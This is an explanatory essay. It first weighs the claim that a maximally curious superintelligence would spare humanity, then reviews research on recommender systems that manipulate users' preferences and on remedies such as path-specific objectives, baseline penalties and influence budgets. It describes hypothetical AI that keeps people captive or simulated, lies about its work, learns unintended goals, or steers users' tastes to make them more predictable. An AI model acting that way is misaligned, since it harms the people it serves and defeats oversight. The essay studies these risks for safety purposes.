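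Musk's argument would be stronger if the machine were curious only about what people would do without its influence, because interfering would then spoil its evidence. Musk made a similar comparison when he told Patel that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them. Such a machine would have a reason not to manipulate people, but the same reason would apply to curing their diseases.

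### Simulating people instead

Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals and run simulations. Most of the simulations would be crude, because those take less computing power.

Simulations might not satisfy a machine that is curious about the people now alive. Suppose its model gives Ruth a 70% chance of playing folk music on a given morning. If it simulates a thousand mornings, the simulated Ruth plays folk on about 700 of them, but the machine learns nothing new about the real Ruth, because the simulation contains only what the machine put into it. Observing the real Ruth for one morning could change its estimate. Scanning her would supply new information, but only once.

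The objection is much stronger if the machine is curious about minds in general. A detailed copy of Ruth would then be worth studying in itself. A learner with unlimited computing power could work out beforehand what the copy would do, but any real machine would have to run the copy to find out, and this might take fewer resources than keeping Ruth alive. Schmidhuber's definition also rewards this kind of study, since a learner can find a shorter description of its data by computing alone.

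### Noise and fingerprints

Alexander suggests that if a machine's curiosity depends on complexity, it might eventually replace people with random noise, which is more complex than they are. This concern applies to a surprise reward but not to ideal information gain or compression progress, although a real machine may still mistake noise for something it could learn.

Another of Alexander's examples does count against ideal information gain. Suppose the most complex and unpredictable thing about people is how their fingerprints form. The machine might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and take no interest in human food or culture. A fingerprint it hasn't examined is a fixed fact it doesn't know, so examining it provides real information. If a print has a thousand independent details, each equally likely to take either of two forms, examining it provides 1,000 bits, while finding out whether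 Ruth prefers jazz or folk provides at most one.

Compression progress handles this case better. Once the machine has learned how prints form, the details of another print don't help it compress anything, so they don't interest it. But the machine would still prefer any subject with more undiscovered patterns than people have, and Schmidhuber himself expects other AIs to be such a subject.

### The efficiency objection

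Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, criticise both Musk and Schmidhuber in the book's online supplement. The supplement's *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* considers an AI that values symmetry, because "truth" and "curiosity" have pleasant associations. Although people are fairly symmetrical, this AI might not spare them, because it could rearrange their atoms into something more symmetrical. Even if it needed people, it could clone the most symmetrical one and store the copies with as few resources as possible.

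Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to farming. People need chickens for eggs, so many chickens live in terrible conditions, because those are the cheapest for producing eggs. Farmers have also bred chickens to lay faster, and companies are trying to make beef without cows. Pressure to treat the animals better comes from people who care about the animals themselves. The same could be said of the chimpanzees in Musk's argument, which have protected zones at least partly because some people care what happens to them.

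Musk compares people with rocks, or with a few more identical robots. A machine that maximises what it learns would compare them with everything else it could make, including, as Mowshowitz points out, AIs that differ from one another. Musk's reply does have some force if the machine's other projects bring diminishing returns. Suppose, with invented figures, that the machine has one unit of resources left, which would yield only 2 bits a day if used on its other projects. A free human society would use the whole unit and yield 5 bits a day. A small number of people in enclosures would yield 4 and use only a tenth of the unit, leaving the rest for its other projects.

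| Use of the last unit | Information per day |
|---|---|
| Other projects only | 2 bits |
| A free society | 5 bits |
| People in enclosures, with the rest for other projects | 4 + 1.8 = 5.8 bits |

Musk would be right that a curious machine has a reason to keep people rather than eliminate them, but it would meet its objective better by keeping only a few, in captivity. A small sample can be nearly as informative as the whole population, because the hundredth person adds little to what the machine knows about people in general.

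With other figures, the free society could rank first, for example if captivity made people much less informative. The efficiency objection therefore doesn't prove that a curious machine would mistreat people. But their freedom would depend on whether the way they want to live happened to be the most efficient way for the machine to learn. Yudkowsky and Soares consider that very unlikely, and neither Musk nor Schmidhuber gives a reason to expect it.

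### Training a machine to be curious

The argument assumes that developers could give a machine the kind of curiosity they wanted, which Alexander doubts. If developers reward an AI whenever it seems curious, it may learn a different goal that produces the same behaviour in training. It might be curious only about things that already exist, for example, and ban people from having children because children would complicate its picture of the world.

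*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It, cites an incident in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. The incident shows that such instructions can have effects the company doesn't want. It is weaker evidence about curiosity, because the instruction concerned what a chatbot should be willing to say.

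Patel also pointed out that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries, so seeking the truth about physics doesn't guarantee good conduct. An AI could design a working engine and still lie to people about what it had done. Musk answered that physics is the one thing an AI can't fool, and that xAI was developing tools to trace an AI's errors and attempts at deception to their origin. Those tools might catch a lie, but they wouldn't give the AI a reason to care about people.

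### Adding other values

The defenders' best reply is that curiosity need not be the machine's only goal. In The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, Schmidhuber compares training an AI to bringing up children. We let children explore but punish them for burning ants with a lens, and so they learn our values. He concedes that nobody can prove they will always do the right thing, especially if they are cleverer than their parents.

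Musk has also named values other than curiosity. Quotewise quotes him, without naming the occasion, as saying that an AI will care about us if it cares about truth, curiosity and beauty. *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (Freedom Bunker, December 2026) reports an interview in which he wanted to give AI American values such as freedom of action and freedom of thought, while acknowledging that not everyone shares them. Freedom of action would protect people from the enclosures in a way that curiosity does not. But including it means choosing whose values to use, which is why he objected in 2023 to programming morality.

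How well a mixture protects people depends on how it combines the goals. Suppose isolating Ruth for a month provides 1 bit and costs her 4 points of welfare, and the machine's reward is

bits gained − weight × welfare lost.

If the weight is 0.1, the experiment scores 0.6 and the machine goes ahead. If the weight is 0.5, it scores −1 and the machine leaves her alone. But at that same weight, an experiment that hurt her just as much and provided 10 bits would score 8, so enough information can outweigh her welfare at any fixed weight. A strict limit, such as allowing only experiments she has freely agreed to, would rule out both. With either design, the added value protects her, and she needs that protection because the machine is curious.

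Musk conceded to Patel that people won't be in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are, that an AI may not keep to its mission, and that he was talking about probabilities. He argues that trying to give it this goal is better than not trying.

Alexander agrees that understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the whole plan for safety. He would start with an AI that follows orders. Its owner could then order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it began to dissect people. An AI built from the start to be as curious as possible would have no reason to obey.

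## Changing the objective to reduce the pressure

Some changes to an objective remove one source of pressure but leave others. An assistant rewarded for net information gain no longer benefits when a person's tastes keep changing. A grounded reward gives no credit for confidence in a wrong answer, and context swapping mostly stops an assistant from benefiting from its own past influence. More general remedies either make the score independent of the changes a system causes in a person or penalize the system for those changes.

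### Finding the incentive in a diagram

Carey and colleagues offer a test for whether a system can have an incentive to control something. The test uses a *causal influence diagram*, which marks the system's decision and its score and has arrows running from causes to effects. The incentive is possible only if arrows lead from the decision to that thing and from that thing to the score. For Ruth's assistant, arrows lead from the recordings through her taste to its points. Her late train also affects what she plays, but the recordings don't affect the train, so the assistant has no incentive to control it.

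The definition behind the test asks what would happen to the score if only Ruth's taste were different. In the first example, thirty mornings of jazz earned 23 points because she formed a habit after ten of them. If she heard the same recordings but kept the taste that thirty mornings of folk would have left her with, the assistant would earn 15. The other 8 points come through her taste, so the incentive is real. (Carey and colleagues proved their result for a single decision, so the thirty mornings have to count as one choice of plan.)

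According to *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, a diagram can establish that an incentive is absent or that one may be present. A diagram alone can't confirm that an incentive is present, because an arrow doesn't show how strong an effect is.

### Scoring predicted clicks

Carey and colleagues propose scoring a feed on the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that her later opinions no longer directly affect the score. The feed remains useful because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, it still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks and so to deliver content the user wants.

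The main weakness is that the prediction may include the change in taste. If the company trains its model on the logs of earlier listeners, some of whom formed a jazz habit, the model may learn that people play about half of their first ten jazz recordings and 90% of the rest. It would then predict 23 points for thirty mornings of jazz, which would restore the incentive even though the model never receives data on Ruth's later choices. *Discovering Agents* (2022) makes a similar objection in general terms. Depending on how the company obtained the user model, the feed may adapt its behaviour to changes in how recommendations influence people, which the paper interprets as influencing them in a goal-directed way.

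Carey and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They suggest a model that treats posts as independent, or one trained on data from users who have each seen only one post. Such a model can't learn that ten mornings of jazz create a habit, but it also can't learn that people tire of hearing the same recording, so the recommendations may get worse.

They also warn about proxies. Suppose the company gives the assistant extra points for every jazz musician Ruth can name. Those points don't depend on her taste, but the recordings that teach her the names may also get her into the habit of listening to jazz.

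With a clean prediction, this remedy removes the pressure to make people predictable, because the real Ruth's habits no longer affect the score. It would also remove the pressure created by a surprise reward if that reward were calculated from simulated choices. It doesn't suit an information-gain reward, because the assistant can't learn anything new about Ruth from a frozen model of her. If the assistant instead learns about her original taste from her real answers, it has a reason to keep that taste from changing.

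### Leaving one path out of the score

Scoring by original opinions also ignores changes that have nothing to do with the system. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes a more selective method. The developers first decide which part of the person's state is "delicate", meaning that the system should not use it as a means to its goal. They then compare each possible action with a default action and count only the effects that don't pass through the delicate part, which keeps the value it would have had under the default:

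path-specific score = score from the recordings played, given the taste Ruth would have had under the default recordings.

Suppose the default is folk, and a friend lends Ruth some jazz records. From the eleventh morning, she would play jazz 90% of the time, whatever the assistant had shown her. An assistant scored on her original taste would keep offering folk. A path-specific score gives the assistant credit for adapting to changes in her taste, but only for changes it didn't cause. The assistant can therefore earn 7 points from ten mornings of folk and 18 from twenty of jazz. The total is 25, compared with 21 for folk throughout.

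This weakens both pressures, since the assistant gains nothing by making a taste steadier or less steady. However, the approach needs a causal model good enough to simulate a taste that nobody can observe, and somebody has to choose the default.

An assistant may also still influence a person's preferences after the incentive to do so is removed. Suppose Ruth starts out playing jazz 75% of the time when it is offered and folk 70%. Jazz is now the better choice even if the assistant gets no credit for making it a habit, so the assistant offers it every morning and she forms the habit anyway.

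### Penalising departures from a baseline

If influence can occur without an incentive, developers may need to measure the influence itself. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose doing this before a company deploys a recommender (*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, 2022). They train a model on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The model estimates each person's next preferences, and an assumed formula converts the estimate into a predicted choice, which they can check against the person's actual choice. They then use the model to simulate how people's preferences would develop under a new recommender.

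They compare the result with two sets of preferences that they consider fairly safe: those the person started with, and those she would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The penalised objective, with equal weights, is

engagement under current preferences + engagement under initial preferences + engagement under the random-recommendation preferences.

All three terms score the items the person picks under the new recommender. If random recommendations would not change Ruth's taste, and each play counts as one point, thirty mornings of jazz score 23 + 15 + 15 = 53. Thirty mornings of folk score higher, at 21 + 21 + 21 = 63.

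Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users. Each preference and each item is a direction on a circle, and engagement is highest when the two directions match. The users start near 130° and tend to move towards preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. Their choices are also less random in some parts of the circle than in others. In the formula for choices, β sets how strongly users favour items that match their preferences, and it is 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. If the feed offers every kind of item equally, the formula gives an average engagement of about 0.45 per choice when β is 1 and 0.86 when it is 4. Less random users therefore yield more engagement, as in Russell's argument about predictable users.

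Reinforcement learning without a penalty moved users' preferences far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. A *myopic* recommender, which considers only the next choice, did the same to a lesser degree. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated runs.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-recommendation preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
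| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, reinforcement learning got the most engagement, but the items users ended up choosing were worth nothing by their original standards. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it is about 30%, which a company would notice. The penalised system's high sum is also less impressive because they trained the system to maximise it.

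A real company couldn't observe its users' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the training using only the learned model of the users. The penalised system again did much better, with a true sum of 15.52 compared with 3.36. But the learned model estimated the unpenalised system's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. A company relying on these estimates would have ranked the two systems correctly but underestimated the harm from the unpenalised one.

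In principle the penalty weakens both pressures. Whether an assistant gives Ruth a fixed habit or keeps unsettling her with unfamiliar music, it leads her to pick recordings that her baseline self would value less. But the experiment tested only an engagement objective, and a large enough reward for information could outweigh the penalty.

The experiment is good evidence that the method can work when its assumptions hold. It is weak evidence of how strongly real recommenders push people, because Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that reinforcement learning would act on the incentive. The method also depends on the assumed formula for how people choose. Their estimates stayed fairly accurate when this formula was moderately wrong. A wrong formula also made the model worse at predicting choices, which would let a company detect the error.

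### The dispute over the baseline

The penalty gives the same totals, 53 and 63, even if Ruth has asked the assistant to help her learn to like jazz, so it then counts against the assistant for doing what she wanted. People often change for good reasons, and a strong enough penalty on every departure would discourage a system from teaching anybody anything.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that initial preferences are a "very crude" baseline and say that nobody should want a system that tries to keep people's preferences static. Ideally, their baseline would be how a person would develop if she could take in all the available content and had full control over her own preferences. Random recommendations are a practical substitute because they at least remove the recommender's objective.

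They don't remove influence, however. In the simulation, random recommendations drew users towards a different part of the circle from the one the trained recommenders favoured. A listener who gets random recordings from an enormous catalogue might lose interest in music, and it isn't obvious why that should be the standard for a healthy change in taste.

Kanwal and Tran argue that the right baseline depends on the setting. For a tutoring program, they suggest comparing pupils with how they would develop under a human tutor. A program that gives a child a love of algebra would then be close to the baseline, but far from a baseline of no tutoring. They also concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect harm such as addiction or discrimination, because leaving people alone preserves the harm.

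A stricter test avoids choosing among a person's possible preferences. Kanwal and Tran describe a criterion from the 2024 paper by Carroll and others that accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person might have. Doing nothing always passes this test, but there may be few other policies that do. Introducing Ruth to opera would fail if even one of her possible future selves would prefer not to have been introduced to it.

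### Changes that people endorse

The alternative is to find out which changes people want. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that causal analysis can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, because a recommender may cause both in the same way. The difference depends on the person's *meta-preferences*, her preferences about her own preferences. Somebody with a guilty pleasure, for example, likes a film but wishes she didn't. Ashton and Franklin also report that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out. A system that protected his dislike would keep him in a preference he doesn't want.

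Ashton and Franklin add that people care about how they change as well as what they change into. Ruth might be glad to come to love jazz by learning its history, but resent coming to love it because her assistant had quietly stopped offering anything else. They propose that a recommender should predict how an item would alter the user's preferences and ask her before showing it, somewhat as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show her the preferences it has inferred. If it has inferred from a few evenings that she loves 1970s musicals, she can say those evenings were an exception.

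Requiring consent to each change could, in principle, block unwanted pushes in either direction. But an assistant rewarded for accurate predictions would still gain from changing people, so it would benefit from selecting which changes to propose. If Ruth would agree either to explore opera or to settle into jazz, the assistant would do better to ask only about jazz, because settling would make her easier to predict. She would still have consented to every change it caused.

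Ashton and Franklin also acknowledge that a recommender might change users' meta-preferences first and then change their preferences with permission. They cite work suggesting that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences, but say that nobody knows how easy they would be to change. Consent also depends on an accurate forecast of how an item will affect a user. A service that can't yet reliably predict whether a user will finish a song is unlikely to be able to make that forecast.

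Asking afterwards is also unreliable, since the system may already have changed the preferences the person judges by. Kanwal and Tran's *reflective endorsement* constraint requires that the person not regret what happened, judging by her preferences at the end. This would rule out a habit that Ruth came to hate, but not the system that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because by then he approves of the conspiracy theories. Kanwal and Tran therefore combine this constraint with others, including a limit on influence.

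### A budget for influence

*Bounded influence* limits changes in a person's preferences whether or not the person approves of them. At each step, the developers measure the gap between the person's expected preferences under the system and under a baseline. Each gap must stay within a cap, and the sum of the gaps over the whole period must stay within a budget. The cap is meant to limit how fast preferences change, and the budget is meant to limit how much they change.

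The formulas work slightly differently. Suppose we measure Ruth's preference by her chance of playing jazz, and in the baseline that chance stays the same for thirty mornings.

| Change caused by the assistant | Largest gap | Sum of the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 40 points higher for one morning | 40 | 40 |
| 5 points higher every morning | 5 | 150 |

A budget of 100 would allow the sudden, short-lived change and forbid the small, lasting one, because a lasting change keeps using up the budget every day. Over a long enough service, any fixed budget would forbid every permanent change, including a welcome one. A cap of 10 on Ruth's distance from the baseline would stop the 40-point jump, but she could still move 10 points overnight, and she could not move 11 points even over ten years. To limit speed, developers would have to cap how much that distance grows from one step to the next.

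The limit also compares only expected preferences, so it can miss both kinds of pressure. Suppose Ruth would normally remain evenly divided between jazz and folk. One assistant keeps her swinging between strong enthusiasm for each. Another strengthens whichever taste she shows first, so she is equally likely to end up devoted to jazz or to folk. In both cases her expected preference is still evenly divided, so the measured gap is zero. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes instead of the average would reveal the pressure in both cases.

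Bounded influence is still useful as a backstop because it doesn't rely on the person's approval, which the system may have shaped. Kanwal and Tran present their formulas as a sketch and do not specify the baseline, the measure of distance or the limits. They report no experiments, so it is unclear whether any setting would stop manipulation without also stopping education.

### What users can do

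All these remedies depend on developers who want to reduce the pressure. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks what users can achieve if a platform maximises only engagement. In his model, a deliberate part of the mind decides whether to play something, and an impulsive part determines how long the person stays with it. One of his examples is a listener who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. If she accepts whatever the service offers, it will learn that she listens to the singer for longer and will recommend the singer.

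She can teach it otherwise by refusing the singer's songs, but then she loses what enjoyment they would have given her. Let b be the value she gets from a calm recording and a the lower value she gets from the singer. If enough other users favour the singer, refusing pays off only if she looks ahead by more than

b/(b − a)

recommendations. With b = 1 and a = 0.8, she needs to look ahead by more than 5. With a = 0.95, the figure is 20, because the refusals cost her nearly as much as she will gain from each better recommendation. A user who is less patient than this does best by her own lights to accept the singer, and the service in effect aligns her with its own objective.

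A cheap signal can help. Suppose the service adds a "not what I want" button that costs Ruth a little effort. She can then make her wishes clear without refusing every song. Shirali shows that if the cost c is small enough, the required horizon falls by the fraction

(a/b) × (time spent on calm music/time spent on the singer) − c/b.

| Value of the singer's songs | Time spent on them, relative to calm music | Cost of the button | Horizon without the button | Horizon with it |
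|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 times as long | 0.1 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 0.95 | 2 times as long | 0.1 | 20 | 12.5 |
| 0.8 | 10 times as long | 0.02 | 5 | 4.7 |

The last row suggests that the more absorbing the unwanted content is, the less the button helps, even if pressing it takes almost no effort.

Some evidence suggests that people try to steer recommenders. Shirali cites two studies, by Haupt and colleagues and by Cen and colleagues, in which users exaggerated how they differed from others to get better recommendations. His own results are purely theoretical and assume that users know what is good for them and that the platform knows how users behave.

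The button also doesn't change the platform's objective. It can correct a mistaken belief about what Ruth wants, but it doesn't remove any reward for making her more predictable or keeping her unsettled. Shirali assumes that a user's interests stay fixed during a session, so his analysis doesn't cover a service that changes them.
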